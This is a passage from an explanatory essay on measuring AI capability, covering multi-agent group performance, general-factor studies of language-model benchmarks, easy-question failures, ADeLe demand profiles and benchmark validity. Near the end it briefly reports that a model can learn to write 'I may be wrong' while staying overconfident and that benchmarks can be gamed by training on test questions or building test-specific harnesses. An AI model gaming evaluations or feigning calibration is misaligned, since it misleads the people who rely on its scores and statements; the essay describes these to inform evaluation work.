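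Kim and colleagues read the records to find out why. In financial analysis, one agent could study a company's official filings while another followed the news and a third looked at its operations, and the lead agent combined their findings. Making an item in *Minecraft* often takes three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the item. Groups gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, and then spent their effort on messages. This matches Woolley's distinction between work that people can do separately and work in which each step depends on the last.

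Kim and colleagues say that they gave single agents and groups equal budgets of reasoning tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), averaging 4,800 per trial. But they also report that single agents achieved about five times as much success per token as hybrid groups. Since the overall success rates were nearly the same, at 46.6 percent for single agents and 45.2 percent for hybrid groups, the hybrid groups must have used about five times as many tokens. Perhaps the equal budget covered the reasoning but not all the messages. Any extra tokens would have helped the groups, so their poor results in *Minecraft* are convincing, but their lead in financial analysis may partly reflect more computation.

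Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. This threshold fits *Minecraft* and SWE-bench but not Workbench, where the single agent succeeded 63 percent of the time and decentralized groups still did slightly better. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding. However, their statistical model represents it with a term that combines the single agent's success rate with the number of agents, and that term was no longer significant once they allowed for having only six benchmarks. Elsewhere they describe the threshold as a pattern and not a confirmed effect, which seems the safer reading.

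Better members don't always make a better group either. On web research, a group with a weak Anthropic model leading strong ones succeeded 42 percent of the time, against 32 percent for a group of only strong models. With OpenAI and Google models, mixing strong and weak members in centralized groups made results worse. A score calculated from the members' individual abilities would not have reflected either effect.

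A group's performance also depends on its size. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents. Decentralized groups of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size, and Kim and colleagues tested no group larger than nine. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that groups building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents, though total token use kept rising as the group grew. For example, if four agents use 150,000 tokens each and eight use 100,000 each, the larger group uses fewer tokens per agent but 800,000 in total, compared with 600,000 for the smaller group.

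Newer models have overtaken the strongest ones in Kim and colleagues' main experiments (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). A newer model might waste less effort on messages, or do so well alone that it has less to gain from a group.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

*Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported on a much larger group of about 10,000 OpenAI agents, which worked for 88 hours and solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

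None of the scores based on individual members describes this result well. The mean is one ten-thousandth of a proof per agent, and the best member might be whichever agent wrote the last line. It is more natural to treat the 10,000 agents as one system with one product. In *Review of Recent Trends in Measuring the Computing Systems Intelligence*, Iantovics, Gligor and colleagues defend this view for cooperating agents in general, arguing that whoever submits a problem may not notice whether one agent or several solved it.

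The number of agents in a group depends on how an agent is defined. Kim and colleagues define an agent as one continuous loop of reasoning and action controlled by one running copy of a language model. By that definition, 10,000 copies of the same model are 10,000 agents. But the ARC-AGI-2 competition accepted several copies of a model as a single entry. Either way of counting is reasonable, as long as a comparison uses the same one for every system.

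The system's boundary is also unclear, since a computer checked the proof and people chose the problem. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. Whether people supplied the method would change the machine's score under Park and colleagues' formula. If finding the method accounts for 6 of the task's 10 units of difficulty, the agents get 10 units if they did everything and 4 if people supplied the method, before any deduction for exchanging information.

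One success isn't enough to estimate a success rate, so to score the system, OpenAI would have to run it on many problems of similar difficulty and report the failures too. It would also have to test other ways of using the same amount of computation. If all the agents ran the whole time, they used 880,000 agent-hours, about as much as 100 agents would use in a year. Comparing the original group with 100 agents running for a year would show how much the group gained from its size and how much from the amount of computation.

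## Do these numbers measure one ability, and do they predict anything?

Researchers rarely have enough data to look for a general factor in groups of machines, but public leaderboards now list hundreds of language models with scores on a dozen or more benchmarks. These scores are enough to check whether models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, as people do.

### One dominant dimension

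The calculation starts with the correlation between every pair of tests. If these are all positive, a single weighted sum of the scores can account for much of the variance, the statistical measure of how much the test takers differ. In the simple case where n tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the best sum accounts for this share:

share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

For 12 unrelated tests, r is 0 and the share is 1/12, or about 8 percent. Human mental tests typically correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50, which gives a share of 50 to 54 percent for 12 tests.

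In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analyzed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but one factor wasn't enough to describe the results, so they settled on three, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next word of a text). Together these accounted for 82 percent of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modeling, which is hard to explain with a single ability. But 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and the three factors fit the data poorly.

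*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), a larger study, analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found one strong general factor. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people. The choice of tests probably explains some of the difference. Nine of the 12 came from the same benchmark, MMLU, and none covered spatial ability. The tests were also very long, with a median of 300 questions, so luck affected the scores less than it affects human test scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people.

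Newer models show the same pattern. Three papers from 2026 all found one dominant dimension: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?*, and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82%, by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66%, by a general factor |
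| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75%, by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, by the first component |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79%, by the first component |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different statistical methods and different numbers of tests. Even five unrelated tests would give 20 percent. The average correlation is easier to compare, and in Zhu's data it was 0.79, far above the human figure. Correlations are high even between different kinds of benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, compared with 0.79 between those in the same category.

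Researchers still disagree about how many smaller factors there are. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six structures for the answers of more than 4,000 models and chose a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, which predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors among 60 models on 44 benchmarks. As Zhu points out, the number depends partly on the analyst's rule for keeping factors.

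### Old models, new models and copies

A strong factor can arise without a single underlying ability. Suppose one old model scores 20 in mathematics and 30 in writing, and another scores 30 in mathematics and 20 in writing. One new model scores 80 in mathematics and 90 in writing, and another scores 90 in mathematics and 80 in writing. Within each pair, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at writing. But across all four models the two skills correlate at 0.95, because the new models are better at both.

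Leaderboards mix generations in the same way, and Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. When Krakauer corrected for this by subtracting each benchmark's trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. Zhu also adjusted for release date, and the main factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, although the uncertainty range included no drop. Release date therefore explains part of the factor, but a large part remains. These corrections may remove too much, since newer models really are more capable.

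Size has a similar effect. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a neural network. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ryan Kearns removed the expected effect of size from each score. According to Zhu, this lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. The correlation with size could mean that a larger network has more general ability, or only that it has room to learn more separate skills.

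Training is another possible cause. Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping internet text, and that developers know the benchmarks and try to improve their scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. In the "contingent" one, each skill requires separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want all the skills. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in either case.

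Epoch AI found a little evidence that improving one skill in a model doesn't improve all the others equally. The first component in its data captured about half the variance. A second, much weaker component, which was only borderline significant, had Claude models at one end and mostly GPT models at the other. Models at the Claude end were relatively good at tasks such as operating a computer and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

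The choice of models also affects the results. Hardy and colleagues note that many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few original models. Ten versions of one strong model then count as ten separate test takers who are all good at everything. This makes the results look more certain than they are, but it probably doesn't create the main factor. Ilić and Gignac discarded 85 percent of their original entries as too similar or no longer available, and found much the same structure as in larger samples. When Zhu kept only one entry per model, the main factor's share rose to 90 percent.

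A harder problem is that factor analysis can only detect abilities that vary between models. The ADeLe Team, which developed a different way of describing abilities, explains that a skill won't appear as a factor if every model in the sample has it or every model lacks it. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing long-term memories under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, so that skill can't account for any difference between them. If half of next year's models could form such memories, a new factor might appear. Human abilities have a much more stable structure, which is one reason factor analysis works better for people.

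All these samples also consist of language models. Correlations would be much weaker in a sample that included a few hundred specialists like AlphaGo, which could only play Go. The evidence therefore supports a general factor among recent language models, not among machines in general. It justifies summarizing the differences between those models with one number, but it doesn't show that one ability causes them.

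### Hard proofs and easy questions

Models can have very uneven abilities even if a single general factor accounts for all the differences between their scores. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 on mathematical proofs and 50, 40 and 30 on counting objects in pictures. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, yet all three models are worse at counting, which most people would find far easier. Factor analysis is based on differences between models, so it can't reveal a weakness they share.

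In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for such weaknesses. Their benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November, has 544 easy questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

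Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try and got at least one answer right in every family of questions. On the strictest score, which requires a model to be right consistently across a family, those five averaged 85.8 percent, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

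Much of this gap follows from the error rate on single questions. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 88.5 percent of the time (0.97⁴). A person who made careless mistakes on 3 percent of the questions would do equally badly. Still, the strict score is the relevant one for anyone who wants a model to work alone, because a process with 100 such steps would finish without an error only about 5 percent of the time.

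The exam also can't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries. Most of the wrong answers (73 percent) involved visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with questions about text and symbols. If a model can help prove a famous theorem but miscounts coffee mugs, no single score describes its abilities well.

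Unevenness is harder to measure among models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* reports that models with similar ranks on Chatbot Arena can have markedly different strengths. After Krakauer subtracted the general factor from five benchmarks, competition mathematics and graduate-level science still had a correlation of 0.59, while graduate-level science and school arithmetic had a correlation of −0.80. Krakauer takes this as a sign of specialized abilities beneath the general one.

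Some of those negative correlations are unavoidable, though. After what five tests have in common is removed, the remainders roughly cancel out, so their average correlation has to be near −1/4 even if they are only noise. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The correlations between particular pairs may still be meaningful, but they come from just 19 models.

### Comparable without being measurable

If systems have uneven abilities, we may not be able to rank every pair of them. Wang argues that comparison is more basic than measurement. We can compare anything we can measure, such as height, but we can sometimes compare things that we can't measure on a single scale.

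Take three systems with scores for reasoning and vision:

| System | Reasoning | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 95 |

A beats B at both reasoning and vision, so A ranks above B whatever the weights. A beats C at reasoning but loses to it at vision, so neither is better overall until someone decides how much each ability counts. Mathematicians call this a partial order, because it ranks some pairs and leaves others undecided. Any single score ranks every pair, but the order of pairs like A and C then depends on the weights.

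The general factor makes this less of a problem for language models. When abilities correlate strongly, a much newer model usually matches or beats an older one at nearly everything, as GPT-5 did with GPT-4. Rivals released at about the same time, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, are harder to rank because each is better at some things. Buyers mostly choose between such rivals, so a single score is least reliable for the comparisons they care about.

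Wang also thinks that most tests measure the wrong thing. They measure a system's skill at a given moment, but he considers the rate at which skill grows with experience closer to intelligence. Suppose two systems both score 80 after the same training, but one started at 75 and the other at 20. The second gained 12 times as many points. Wang argues that skill is a reasonable guide to learning ability in people because they start from similar levels. Computer systems don't, so a tester would also need to know the starting score.

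This is close to Chollet's definition, and both are hard to apply because outsiders can't observe how much training each skill required. Wang's distinction is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of learning ability, but a buyer who needs a report written today may reasonably care more about skill.

### Predicting one benchmark from the others

A score can be useful even if nobody knows what it measures, as long as it predicts something. Human IQ scores, for example, predict success in education. Zhu tested whether benchmarks can predict in a similar way by taking four that imitate paid work, hiding one at a time, and estimating its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. The four cover work such as professional documents, tasks in a computer terminal and customer service at a bank.

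| Information used for the prediction | Share of variance predicted |
|---|---|
| Release date and size of the model | 46% |
| Average score on the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 81% |

A single average predicts well here. Using three factors instead improves the prediction only slightly, and the improvement disappeared when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. The small advantage of three factors suggests that the benchmarks contain some information that an average loses.

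The results are weaker evidence about real work. Three of the other eleven benchmarks also imitate paid work, so the average already contained similar tasks. Zhu also notes that the predictor and the scores it predicts come from the same leaderboard. Finding out whether a high-scoring model will do well in an actual office would require independent evidence from that office.

### Eighteen kinds of demand

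*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting which questions a model will get wrong, a separate problem from predicting its average score on a benchmark. The method, called ADeLe (AI evaluation with demand levels) and later published in *Nature*, rates each question's demands and each model's abilities on the same scales.

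The method has 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention, social understanding and several kinds of knowledge. According to *Scales++* (2025), which uses most of the same scales, GPT-4o follows a written rubric to rate each question from 0 to 5 on each scale. The ADeLe Team's *ADeLe v1.0* covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Researchers then give the questions to a model and plot its success rate against the questions' level on each scale. If the model nearly always succeeds at level 1 of logical reasoning and succeeds half the time at level 3, its ability on that scale is about 3.

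An example shows what a profile can add:

| | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Question X demands | 2 | 3 |
| Question Y demands | 4 | 1 |
| Model A's ability | 3 | 4 |
| Model B's ability | 5 | 2 |

Both questions have an average demand of 2.5, and both models have an average ability of 3.5. A single score for each model and a single difficulty for each question would therefore give the same prediction in all four cases. The profiles suggest that A will probably answer X and fail Y, while B will do the reverse.

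Zhou and colleagues turned profiles into probabilities by training a separate program, called an assessor, on the demand levels of questions and the results of each model. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the assessor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect assessor scores 1.

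For new questions from familiar tasks, the ADeLe Team reports values between 0.78 and 0.88 for 15 models, averaging about 0.82. For tasks absent from the assessor's training data, the values were between 0.73 and 0.85, averaging about 0.80. The small drop is encouraging because the main purpose of such a method is to predict performance on unfamiliar tasks.

A model's overall score alone would get exactly 0.5 on this measure, because it gives every question the same chance of success. A fairer comparison would be with a method that combines the overall score with a difficulty for each question, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does for each benchmark. The ADeLe Team found that one of its scales, the time a task takes people, was a very good predictor, but that adding the other scales improved the predictions substantially. METR's time horizon is also based on the time a task takes people.

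ADeLe's scales also don't depend on who else took the test, unlike a human IQ or Epoch AI's index. A question rated level 4 for reasoning under the rubric stays at level 4 when better models arrive. The C-test's letter sequences have the same advantage, although their difficulty was calculated rather than judged by a language model, as ADeLe's is.

People also had to choose the 18 scales, but the ADeLe Team argues that the first choice isn't very important, because researchers can check which scales help to predict results and drop the others. The designers of washing machine quotients had no such check. However, the most capable of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, so the published accuracy doesn't show how well ADeLe predicts the work of current agents, which may use tools for hours. The team is asking for help with newer versions.

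### A competition in prediction

Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* describes a contest on the same problem with newer data. Each team submits a program that receives a question and a description of an AI system, including the harness it used, and returns the probability that the system answered the question correctly. The organizers keep the evaluation questions and answers out of the public training data.

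Each program's Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability it predicted and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better: a prediction of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the system was right and 0.81 if it was wrong. Unlike AUROC, the Brier score penalizes a program that ranks the questions correctly but gives all of them probabilities that are too high.

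A program that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25, which is too easy a standard for strong models. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a program that always outputs 0.9 scores 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, without using the questions. An entry must score lower than that to show that it captures more than the model's average accuracy. Submissions were scheduled to close on November 30, 2026, with the organizers' analysis starting the next day and a paper on the results to follow.

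### Do benchmarks measure what their designers claim?

A benchmark can predict results on other benchmarks and still have a misleading name. For example, a test of medical calculation might mostly measure careful reading. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in 2025. According to Zhu's summary of the review, only 53.4 percent came with any evidence that they measured what they were intended to measure, and 16 percent gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests when comparing models.

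The missing uncertainty estimates matter because many published differences are small. A model that gets 80 percent on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so another model's 83 percent may be higher only by chance. The other benchmarks may still be valid, but without validity evidence, readers have little beyond a benchmark's name to help them interpret its scores.

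The ADeLe Team used its scales to check 14 benchmarks. For each one, it listed the abilities the designers said they were testing and compared them with the abilities the questions tested according to the rubrics. The overlap was highest for SciBench, a collection of science problems, where two of the five abilities that appeared on at least one list were on both (40 percent). Nine benchmarks had no overlap, including questions from the SAT and LSAT, two American admissions tests.

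A result of zero is severe, and it depends on ADeLe's own scales and on how the team translated the designers' claims into them. Also, the SAT was designed to compare students, so it may work better for people than for models. But the comparison shows which unintended demands a benchmark contains, which helps its designers fix it.

Zhu suggests two checks for claims that a new benchmark measures something new. The first is whether the benchmark forms a factor separate from the general one after removing the effect of release date. The second is whether several factors predict its scores better than one average does. The four benchmarks that imitate paid work failed the first check and passed the second, at least with the best prediction methods. They therefore don't measure a clearly separate ability, but reporting their scores separately still gives buyers some information.

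### The same questions for each kind of test

When people care about a score, they start to aim for it. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, warn that a popular benchmark can end up measuring how familiar models are with it. They add that a model can learn to write "I may be wrong" while staying overconfident. They propose changing the questions and profiling each model's behavior instead of ranking models, but they don't test this approach. The three kinds of test can be gamed in different ways, and they have different strengths and limits.

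| Question | Turing test | Quotients | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it measure? | How human a machine seems to its judges | Depends on the quotient: puzzles solved, features of an appliance, rewards earned in simple programs or an average of benchmarks | Success on a fixed set of tasks, with particular software and settings |
| Does the result repeat? | Fairly well with the same prompt, but a different prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate | Only roughly for puzzle IQs: two copies of a ranking, eight days apart, gave one model 127 and 118 | Averages are steadier than single answers, and changing the harness can change both |
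| Does it compare unlike systems fairly? | No, because a capable machine that doesn't sound human fails | Not reliably: nobody has shown that IQ puzzles measure the same thing in people and models | Only for the tasks it contains, and only if the systems have similar tools and computing power |
| What does it predict? | Whether similar judges will take the machine for a person in a similar conversation | For puzzle IQs, success on similar puzzles; for averages of benchmarks, much of the variation on related benchmarks | Results on related benchmarks, but success on particular questions only with extra information such as a demand profile |
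| How can someone game it? | By giving the machine a persona, slang or deliberate mistakes | By training on similar puzzles, adding features that score well or choosing favorable weights | By training on the questions or close copies, or by building a harness for the test |
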